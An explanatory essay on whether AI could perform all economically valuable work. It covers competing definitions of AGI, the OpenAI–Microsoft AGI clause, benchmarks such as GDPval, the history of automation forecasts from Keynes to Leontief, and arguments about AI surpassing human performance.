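# Whether AI Could Do All Economically Valuable Work, and What That Would Mean for Jobs

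## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Full automation is the condition in which machines can do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people. No economy has ever come near it. Some of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now pursue something close to it as a stated goal, though, and economists have begun to work out what would follow if those companies succeeded. The claim that AI could come to do all economically valuable work bundles together four questions:

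1. Could AI match or exceed people at every kind of paid task?
2. How far has it got?
3. When might it manage the rest?
4. What would then happen to jobs and wages?

Someone's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. A person can believe that machines will one day outdo people at everything and still expect nearly everyone to have a job, or expect full automation to end most employment but think it is a century away. Much of the public argument about AI and jobs comes from people answering different questions on this list.

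The companies call this goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. An opinion essay, TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, gives a common definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires outperforming humans at most such work rather than all of it, and rival definitions set different thresholds. The essay reports that industry leaders expect AGI between 2026 and 2035, and that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. These people know the technology well but also have a lot of money at stake in it. The essay itself worries that a government or company that no longer needs workers has less reason to look after them, since work is most people's main source of bargaining power.

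Economists mostly take the technology as given and study its consequences. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe a conference in September 2025 at which they told contributors to assume AI at or beyond the level of the best human minds in almost every cognitive field. The resulting chapters all depend on that assumption, but their conclusions differ. In Pascual Restrepo's model, wages converge on the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's work. Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. To support the view that such AI is possible, the three editors cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued in 2017 that the brain is a computer made of meat with "no magic there". His argument is a reason to think machines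 could in principle do what brains do, but it doesn't establish when they might do so or at what cost.

Critics dispute different parts of the claim. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors wrote in 2015 that it is "nonsensical" to imagine robots with both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes this passage and disputes the conclusion they drew from it. A 2016 brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy instead questioned what machines could do, calling the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgment and common sense "immense". The brief was about the computing of 2016, before general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can apply to many unrelated tasks without rebuilding them for each.

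### An accountant's week

In one week, an accountant at a small firm might match a client's bank records to its invoices, draft tax returns, phone a restaurant owner who has lost half his receipts, and advise him whether to lease or buy a new oven. She might also sign off a set of accounts, which she must answer for if they are wrong. Each of these is a task, a single piece of work with a recognisable result. Her job is all of these tasks and the responsibility for them.

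An AI that drafts flawless tax returns has taken over one part of an accountant's job. Her employer might then give her more clients, cut fees, or employ fewer accountants. The AI's skill at tax returns is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

Even if the AI can draft returns, the firm may not use it. The client's records may be in old software, the insurer may refuse to cover machine-drafted returns, or checking the drafts may take as long as writing them. Claims about what AI can do (capability) therefore need different evidence from claims about what firms use it for (adoption), such as test scores for capability and business surveys for adoption.

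Now suppose the AI is faster than she is at everything, including the advice. It then has an absolute advantage in every task she does, because it produces more per hour. She can still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, which means she gives up less other output to do them than the AI would. An hour of computing spent advising the restaurant is an hour not spent on tax returns, which the AI drafts far faster than she does. When she spends an hour on advice, she gives up only the fraction of a return she would otherwise have drafted. So long as computing is scarce, the two of them produce more in total if the AI sticks to returns and she gives the advice. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, sums up the rule as giving work to whoever is "more better" at it.

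Comparative advantage determines which work she would do. To explain what that work pays, economists use the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more hour of work. Suppose one more hour of her time lets the firm bill clients an extra $90, after all other costs. The firm gains at any wage below $90 and loses at any wage above it. If her employer pays $50, a rival can offer $60 and still profit, and the bidding stops only near $90. Real employers can often pay less because changing jobs is a nuisance, but they will not knowingly pay more for long.

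AI can raise or lower that figure. If software drafts the returns, the accountant can serve more clients, and an hour of her advice brings in more than before. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, pessimists miss this effect, in which automation raises the value of the tasks that only workers can supply. But she could gain from AI for years and then lose if it later gives equally good advice for $5 an hour, and there is plenty of it, because few clients will then pay $90 for hers.

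### Keynes, Simon and Leontief

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes told readers that they would soon hear a great deal about "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years, barring major wars and large population growth, living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would choose to work far less. He thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy their lingering urge to be useful, but he dreaded the boredom that so much free time could bring.

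Keynes was wrong about working hours. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction about work "far off the mark". Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a blog post on the history of fears about automation, argues that forecasts of very short working weeks fail because they assume production will soon satisfy everyone's desires, whereas technology keeps creating goods that people did not know they wanted. Few Americans would accept the medicine or housing of an earlier generation in exchange for more time off. Keynes granted that the desire to outdo one's neighbours may be insatiable, but he treated other needs as ones that could be fully met.

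Thirty years later the forecasts were about capability. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, as the source. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dates the line to 1960 and restores the sentences around it, which greatly qualify the forecast. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in handling rough and irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face service. Simon reasoned that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, firms would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

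The most famous prediction of total automation came from someone who did not expect it to end employment. According to Muehlhauser, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed at a similar date for a useful artificial brain in 1959, but concluded that people would no longer need to work once such machines could design better ones. The public was nervous too. Unemployment reached seven per cent at one point in the Kennedy and early Johnson years, and automation came under suspicion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013).

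Twenty years later, no such machine had been built. Simon had expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, and thought matching eyes, hands and legs would take longer. Langlois found in 2002 that nothing of the kind had happened in the 1970s, but judged that Simon's account of how people and machines would divide the work had held up remarkably well. The missed deadline is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it tells us much less about whether machines could ever do the work.

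The comparison with horses comes from Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate in economics. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) first uses it to show that rising output per worker doesn't prove that workers' jobs are safe. If the harvest stays constant while farmers get rid of horses, the "productivity" of the remaining horses rises. The same was happening with telephone operators. Handling a million long-distance calls had once taken several thousand operators, but thirty years later it took only a few dozen, and output per operator would become infinite when the last one left.

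Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, went further and expected people's role in production to shrink as the role of horses had before tractors replaced all the horses. Leontief's reason, given in a 1982 essay that Conversable Economist quotes, was that earlier machines had displaced muscle but the new ones would "take over the functions of the human nervous system". Leontief did not think people would accept being replaced as horses were, since people can reason and vote. In the past, they had taken much of the potential unemployment as leisure. The average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but then it stopped falling and was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Leontief proposed shortening hours again and supporting family incomes while doing so.

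American unemployment was above ten per cent when Leontief's 1982 essay appeared, and he saw each business cycle leaving the rate higher than the last. That pattern did not continue, and Conversable Economist points to several later periods with unemployment at 5.5 per cent or lower. It says Leontief was more accurate in forecasting growing income inequality.

### Why earlier machines did not end employment

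Horses, too, benefited from machines for a long time. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that a horse on an English canal towpath could move about fifty times the weight it could pull on a road. Cheaper haulage increased traffic so much that total demand for horses at least held steady, although observers had expected canals to put horses out of work. Railways did destroy long-distance coaching. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

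Human workers have had the same two kinds of protection. First, when a machine makes something cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, so the amount of work is not fixed (economists call the belief that it is the lump of labour fallacy). Second, a machine that takes over one task tends to create others around it. Automatic exchanges replaced Leontief's telephone operators, but Langlois points out that the exchanges also needed skilled technicians and later programmers. Such shifts can be large. Farming employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers in the early 1930s and 2 to 3 per cent by 1982, by the figures in Conversable Economist, and over that half-century the workforce moved into other work. Employment survived, but the move was extraordinarily disruptive and hurt workers.

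Both protections depended on machines being unable to do the neighbouring tasks. A lorry could bring a parcel to the door, which a locomotive could not. Petrol engines became a general substitute for horses, but only after decades of improvement. Farmers could still read in a 1915 tractor sales booklet that some horses would always be necessary, and in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960 the country's horse population was 85 per cent below its peak. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* argues that comparative advantage did not protect horses, because the work left to them brought in less than the cost of keeping them.

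Simon's 1965 book compared workers with horses in its first chapter. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) summarises the argument: horses existed only as long as the market paid for them, so their numbers fell soon after demand did, which need not happen with workers. Simon also argued that better technology raises wages as long as interest rates don't change. People, unlike horses, can also own machines. Leontief's example was a prosperous Iowa farm family whose earnings from labour might be lower than fifty years before, but who lived much better on the return from their equipment. Such returns support the incomes of people who own equipment, but they don't guarantee anyone a job.

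The present claim is new in its breadth. In 1960 Simon listed the abilities that machines had so far left to people: a brain that can work on any problem, versatile senses and hands, and legs that can cross rough ground. Earlier automation took over power and repetitive movement, and later routine calculation, but it left most of these abilities to people, so displaced workers could move to other work. The claim about AI, once robots are included, covers the whole list. TIME describes the result as capital fully substituting for labour for the first time in history.

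Leontief said something similar about the computers of 1982, and the predicted unemployment did not come, so there is reason to be wary of claims that this time is different. But the record of past automation is weaker reassurance than it looks, because each time people could still do things that machines could not. If AI can learn new tasks as readily as it took over the old ones, a new industry will certainly need more computers and robots, but whether it also needs people will depend on what people and machines cost and how much computing power is available.

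## Choosing what counts as all economically valuable work

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The company isn't officially calling the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

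Before judging any claim about AI doing all economically valuable work, people have to decide five things: which tasks count, whom the AI has to beat, how much it may cost, how much help people may give it, and whether a single system has to do everything. Two people who agree on every fact about Astra can still disagree about whether it is AGI because they decided these things differently.

### Five things to fix

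A definition can cover all tasks or only most of them, and it can include physical work or only work done on a computer. An AI that could do every desk job but nothing else would meet some definitions of AGI, even though it couldn't replace cleaners, roofers or surgeons. A definition that uses "most" also needs to specify whether it means most tasks, most hours or most wages, because these are different measures.

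The choice of which workers to compare the AI with matters as much. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant compares the AI with whoever would otherwise do the work, usually someone of ordinary skill, so the AI doesn't need to outperform the country's best accountants to take the job. But in litigation or scientific research, where being slightly better than a rival can decide the outcome, an AI that only matches the average worker may be of little value.

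Cost also matters. If an AI gives sound business advice for $400 an hour and the accountant gives it for $90, the AI can do the work, but she keeps it. The AI's cost has to include failures and checking. Brockman argued at the Astra launch that customers should look at the price per task and ignore the price per token (the fragment of text that AI companies use as a unit for charging). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) explains that an expensive model that gets a job right the first time can cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries and human corrections.

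It is harder to decide how much human help the definition should allow. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes telling Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped it there, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money for a poor product. He suspects that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. So the AI may be close to running a small firm if the definition allows those hours, but Mollick thinks it probably can't do so independently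 yet.

The last choice is whether a single system must do all the work. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies advanced AI, describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines the best specialised programs and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. Whether one system or a thousand separate ones can do workers' existing jobs makes little difference to those jobs, but it makes a large difference to what work they can move to next. A collection of specialised programs leaves all other tasks to people until somebody builds another program, whereas a general-purpose system might take over those tasks at once.

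Even what counts as a single AI system is unclear, because developers add a scaffold to the model, meaning software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. TechRepublic reports that the model Claude Opus 5 scored roughly 30 per cent by itself on ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems, while the chipmaker NVIDIA got 100 per cent by giving the same model elaborate memory and tools. NVIDIA's result was on the test's public set of 25 environments. OpenAI reported 98.6 per cent for Astra, but Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, cautions that Astra ran in OpenAI's own set-up and that the models listed with it on the leaderboard may have run in different ones.

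### The main definitions

TIME's definition of AGI, with its threshold of "most economically valuable work", comes from OpenAI's charter. It requires "highly autonomous" systems, which rules out much human help. Physical work counts, since the charter makes no exception for it. The charter doesn't mention cost or specify which humans the systems must outperform or how to measure "most". AGI in this sense could arrive while people still did nearly half of all paid work better than any machine.

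Economists who model the whole economy tend to want a stricter definition. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh define AGI as AI that can perform "all tasks that humans can perform". They assume that work breaks down into very small tasks of differing complexity, and that technology automates steadily more complex ones. Under these assumptions, AI can automate all work only if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do.

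In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must have at least the potential to completely automate economically important jobs. MIRI points out that Nilsson first wanted programs to perform the jobs, then settled for the capability to automate them, partly because many of the jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include physical work, such as housekeeping cleaner, as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

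To turn the employment test into a measurement, MIRI suggests drawing up a standard list of jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. No single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, so the comparison with humans is a little unfair. A bigger problem is that examiners write these exams for people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that they assume everyone taking the exams shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a driving test can almost certainly also recognise a child in a Halloween costume, so examiners don't check for that ability, but they would need to check for it in a machine.

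The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers using two differently worded questions about when AI could do all human work. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", which is achieved when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions cover feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude cases where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury. Because occupations are made of tasks, the two milestones should fall at about the same time, but researchers have predicted full automation of labor decades later, which shows how much a question's wording can affect experts' answers.

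*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a more detailed milestone. A commercially available AI system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The quality standard is high, but the cost limit is loose enough that a system could meet the milestone and still be so expensive that few employers would switch. The institute asked whether, and when, more than half of its own panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than asking directly when one would exist.

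Mollick's definition is the narrowest. It requires an AI to be "as good as most human experts" at most of the intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He says this excludes dealing with the physical world and other people, as well as most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even by this definition, he judges that Fable 5.2 only "almost" qualifies. He calls it "jagged AGI" because it is still much worse than a person at parts of many tasks.

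| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Cost | Human help | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Open | Little | Open |
| *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* | All tasks people can perform | People in general | Open | Open | Many allowed |
| Nilsson's employment test | Economically important jobs, some of them physical | Someone who can do the job | Open | None | Many allowed |
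| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Every task | Human workers | Below the human cost | None | Many allowed |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Every occupation | Human workers | Below the human cost | None | Many allowed |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90 per cent of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times the human cost | Open | One |
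| Mollick | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Most human experts | Open | Open | One |

The AI Impacts questions come closest to describing full automation, because they cover all work and take cost into account. Brockman's statement about Astra is a much smaller claim, namely that AI outperforms people only at most valuable work.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, observes that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on one in 2023: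 AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is a poor measure of what AI can do, although it is easy to audit. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that doesn't outperform people at most kinds of work. An AI that could do every job might earn its owner much less if competitors sold equally good ones.

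In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 regardless, and would cover models built after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel members or specify a test for them to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

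That arrangement seems to have lasted six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is no longer in effect, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads it the same way. If they are right, a declaration of AGI no longer changes what either company owes the other, and the panel no longer has a role.

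So when Brockman spoke in September, probably no outside body was responsible for checking what he said. OpenAI has its own test, GDPval, a set of professional work tasks that bears directly on the charter's definition. But TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials for Astra didn't include GDPval results.

### Listing the work and weighing it

To measure how much of an economy's work AI can do, researchers need a list of that work. Most of them start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides each occupation into tasks and rates every task for relevance, importance and frequency. They then have to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a town has 100 care workers on $15 an hour and 10 lawyers on $150 an hour, all working the same hours, and an AI learns to do everything the lawyers do. The AI can do 9 per cent of the town's work if researchers weight the work by hours,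 and half if they weight it by wages.

Both weightings are reasonable. Weighting by hours shows how many people's working lives the AI could affect, and weighting by wages shows how much employers currently pay for what it can do. Neither counts unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

A dispute from the 2010s shows that the unit matters even more than the weights. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Their unit was the whole occupation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to extend those labels to 702 occupations, using nine O*NET ratings such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each occupation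 one probability of automation, and they counted everyone in an occupation above 70 per cent as at high risk.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in a 2016 paper for the OECD that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and auditing clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but in a survey that asked individual workers about their tasks, about three-quarters of these clerks reported group work, face-to-face contact or both. When Arntz and colleagues let the risk vary from worker to worker, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 per cent, in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also at the OECD, used a similar method in 2018 and got 14 per cent across 32 countries.

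Both replies relied on the judgements that Frey and Osborne had collected about what machines could do. The fall from 47 per cent to 9 therefore comes almost entirely from counting tasks person by person instead of treating each occupation as a block. All three numbers start from opinions about the machines of 2013, so none of them shows what AI can do in 2026.

### How much of the economy GDPval covers

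*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent attempt to choose a representative set of work. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP, and within each sector it selected the "predominantly digital" occupations whose workers earn the most in total. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, labelled at least 60 per cent of its O*NET tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by their O*NET ratings. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

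Patwardhan and colleagues took their wage figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates for May 2024, which cover about 154 million jobs with an average annual wage of roughly $68,000, or about $10.5 trillion in total. The 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion, or 29 per cent of American wages by this measure. In the national accounts, which measure pay more broadly, total wages and salaries are a little above $12 trillion, so the share is about a quarter.

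Even 29 per cent is generous, because it includes the whole salary of everyone in the 44 occupations. Up to 40 per cent of the weighted tasks in an occupation could be non-digital without disqualifying it. If every occupation had only just met the threshold, and pay followed the task weights, the digital tasks would account for about 17 per cent of all wages. The true figure for digital work in these occupations lies somewhere between 17 and 29 per cent. Outside it are:

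- manual and physical tasks, wherever they occur;
- every occupation with less than 60 per cent digital tasks;
- desk occupations that earn too little in total to reach the top of their sector;
- occupations based in sectors below the 5 per cent line, such as construction, farming, and hotels and restaurants;
- tasks within the 44 occupations that involve talking to other people, extensive unwritten know-how, proprietary software or identifiable personal data;
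- the work of the self-employed, whom the wage survey leaves out.

A perfect score on GDPval would show that an AI can do a valuable minority of American work. The AI might well be able to do similar desk work elsewhere in the economy, since the 44 occupations tested are a sample, but that is an inference. The score would be no evidence of whether it could do physical work such as laying bricks.

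In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis call it a mistake to select domains by their percentage of GDP or from O*NET. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven across the economy and that many tasks already can't justify paying for a model as expensive as Fable 5.2. A test of the most advanced models should therefore concentrate on the work where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers eleven domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI that improves AI, hardware design, materials science, AI alignment and software engineering.

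They have a point about GDP. Much of real estate's contribution to GDP is rent, including the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying themselves, and none of that is pay for work. Wages also understate the value of work whose benefits spread widely. Few people design chips, but a better chip makes every AI system cheaper to run. The SemiAnalysis list may well be better for judging which model is ahead or where AI will have large effects first. But it can't be used to measure how close AI is to doing all valuable work, because that depends on the ordinary tasks it omits. If a task doesn't justify the price of the best model, either a cheaper model does it or a person keeps doing it, and workers need to know which will happen.

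### Common errors

People often change the definition partway through an argument. Someone starts from the claim that AI outperforms most experts at most computer tasks, which is roughly Mollick's standard, and concludes that nobody will have a job, which would require both something like the AI Impacts standard and a theory of wages. This happens in careful work too. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's report sets the threshold at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes the same milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

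Sceptics face the opposite accusation, that they change the test whenever a machine passes it. Sometimes they are right to change it. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Chess programs later beat the best human players but could do almost nothing else. Chess had been a poor test of general ability, so it made sense to drop it. But sceptics can't fairly refuse to count a task as automated just because people have since found other things to do.

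The weights can shift in the same way. For example, the American workforce moved out of farming between the early 1930s and 1982. Machines have taken over a large part of the economy's work as measured by the jobs of 1930, but they seem to have done much less as measured by the jobs of 1982, because by then almost no one was paid to do the work they had taken over. Someone who updates the weights every year could report that people still do most of the work even as AI automates one occupation after another, while someone who never updates them will miss the new occupations. Either method is defensible if used consistently.

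A second error is to count a job as done once AI can do its listed tasks. The accountant's list might include preparing tax returns and reconciling records, but somebody also has to notice that the restaurant owner's figures make no sense and work out what to ask him. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's instructions supply the full context of each task, whereas workers often have to put effort into finding it. The models did worse when given less context. Mollick saw a similar problem when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each fault he pointed out within minutes, but it didn't detect any of them by itself.

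This error can also make a job look safer than it is. Davis argues that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so matching human abilities may be irrelevant to whether it replaces them. Automatic telephone exchanges removed the need to talk to callers or plug in cords, rather than doing those tasks themselves. Likewise, an accountant's clients might no longer need someone to sort their receipts if their tills sent records straight to the tax office.

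Finally, O*NET leaves out some work. It describes occupations as they exist, so it is slow to add tasks that AI creates, such as checking machine-drafted tax returns. It also omits what an accountant knows about a particular client and the favours colleagues do to cover each other's mistakes. Leaving this work out overstates the share that AI can do if people are better at it, but makes no difference if AI could do it just as well. The list doesn't show which is the case, so the best evidence comes from using AI in real workplaces and seeing what still goes wrong.

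## Deciding whether human performance is a limit for AI

Definitions of AGI all measure AI against people, whether average workers or professionals at the 90th percentile. This makes it easy to assume that human performance is also the limit, especially since AI systems learn so much from what people have written. If it were the limit, full automation would still be possible, since machines would only need to match people. But employers would adopt AI mainly to save money, and the best litigators and researchers would have much less to fear.

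### The argument against a human limit

The argument that AI need not stop at the human level has three premises:

1. Developers train AI systems to get a higher score, and nothing in the training marks the score that a person would get.
2. Brains face limits of size, speed and lifetime that machines do not.
3. AI systems have already passed people in many tasks.

Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside a model in whatever direction raises its score. A chess program's score might be the number of games it wins, and the procedure is the same whether the program plays like a beginner or better than the world champion. Language models are a partial exception. Their training begins with predicting text that people wrote, and a perfect prediction would reproduce the writers' mistakes. But predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist can read a melting point off an instrument,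 while predicting the number takes some knowledge of chemistry. Developers also train language models further on tasks that have their own scores, such as writing software that has to pass a set of tests.

The second premise is that hardware limits people more than it limits AI. Human brain size is constrained because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the switches on a chip can change state billions of times a second. When an accountant retires after forty years, her successor has to learn most of what she knew from scratch. An AI company can add chips, train for longer and keep everything the system has learned. These advantages don't guarantee that a bigger machine will be more intelligent, since a warehouse full of pocket calculators is also larger and faster than a brain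 but isn't smarter.

The third premise is well documented. Machines surpassed people long ago at arithmetic and chess, and later at Go. But the tasks that machines mastered first may be unusually easy for them, so this record doesn't establish that machines will surpass people at the rest. Together, the three premises shift the burden of proof. Anyone who thinks people are already at the limit in some task needs a reason specific to that task.

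### How AI systems get past people

The simplest way for a model to go beyond imitating people is trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the result. The model writes a program, the computer runs it against a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Because the tests check only the result, the model can learn methods that no person has used.

In games, a system can also produce its own opponents. The AI company DeepMind gave its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games. The program played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Self-play works in Go because the rules are complete and the winner is always clear. Nobody has a simulator that accurate for work with human clients, such as a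 restaurant owner who has lost half his receipts.

A system that is usually wrong can still solve a problem by making many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof each time it tries, and each try is independent. With 500 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. But this only helps if there is a way to identify a correct proof among the 500 attempts.

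Speed and copying make such searches practical. Once an AI can do a task, a firm can run a thousand copies of it for as long as the firm is willing to pay for the computing, which it can't do with its best accountant. A faster system can also try, test and revise many times before a person finishes a first draft.

### Learning from people and beating all of them

It seems odd that a system could learn only from human examples and still outdo every person who supplied them. A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose that five judges answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 70 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

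- all five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168;
- exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360;
- exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309.

If five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 25 such judges, the figure is about 98 per cent. A model that learned from all the judges' answers and always gave the most common one would be more accurate than any single judge.

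In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. When they made it nearly always choose the move it gave the highest probability, it played at a rating of around 1,500. Weak players rarely make the same blunder, so the blunders mostly cancelled out.

Voting helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a fifth of the questions all five share a misconception from the same textbook, and on the rest each is right 87.5 per cent of the time, independently. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 79 per cent of the time, and adding more judges could not raise that above 80. Asking the same model five times has this weakness too, because all the copies learned the same misconceptions. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more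 often than right. If five independent judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time.

Pooling also brings together knowledge that no single expert has. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another borrowed from a different branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended it in another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to results that OpenAI released in October, Sauer reports finding the trick and both papers in the AI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". An expert on either problem might never have come across the trick, but a model that has learned from most of the published literature can try it on any problem.

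### Reasons a task might have a lower ceiling

Some tasks have a perfect score that good professionals already reach. No one can improve a tax return that is correct and claims every allowance, for example. An AI can't produce better results than these professionals on such tasks, but it can still do them faster and more cheaply, which is enough reason for an employer to use it.

In other tasks, chance limits how well any person or machine can perform. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this limit in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations are so severe that a machine can far outperform people.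 Their two main examples of tasks unlike chess are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that most of the remaining error in both is unavoidable and that trained people are already close to the limit, so AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software tools. *AI as Normal Technology* also warns against generalising from games, because speed rarely matters as much elsewhere.

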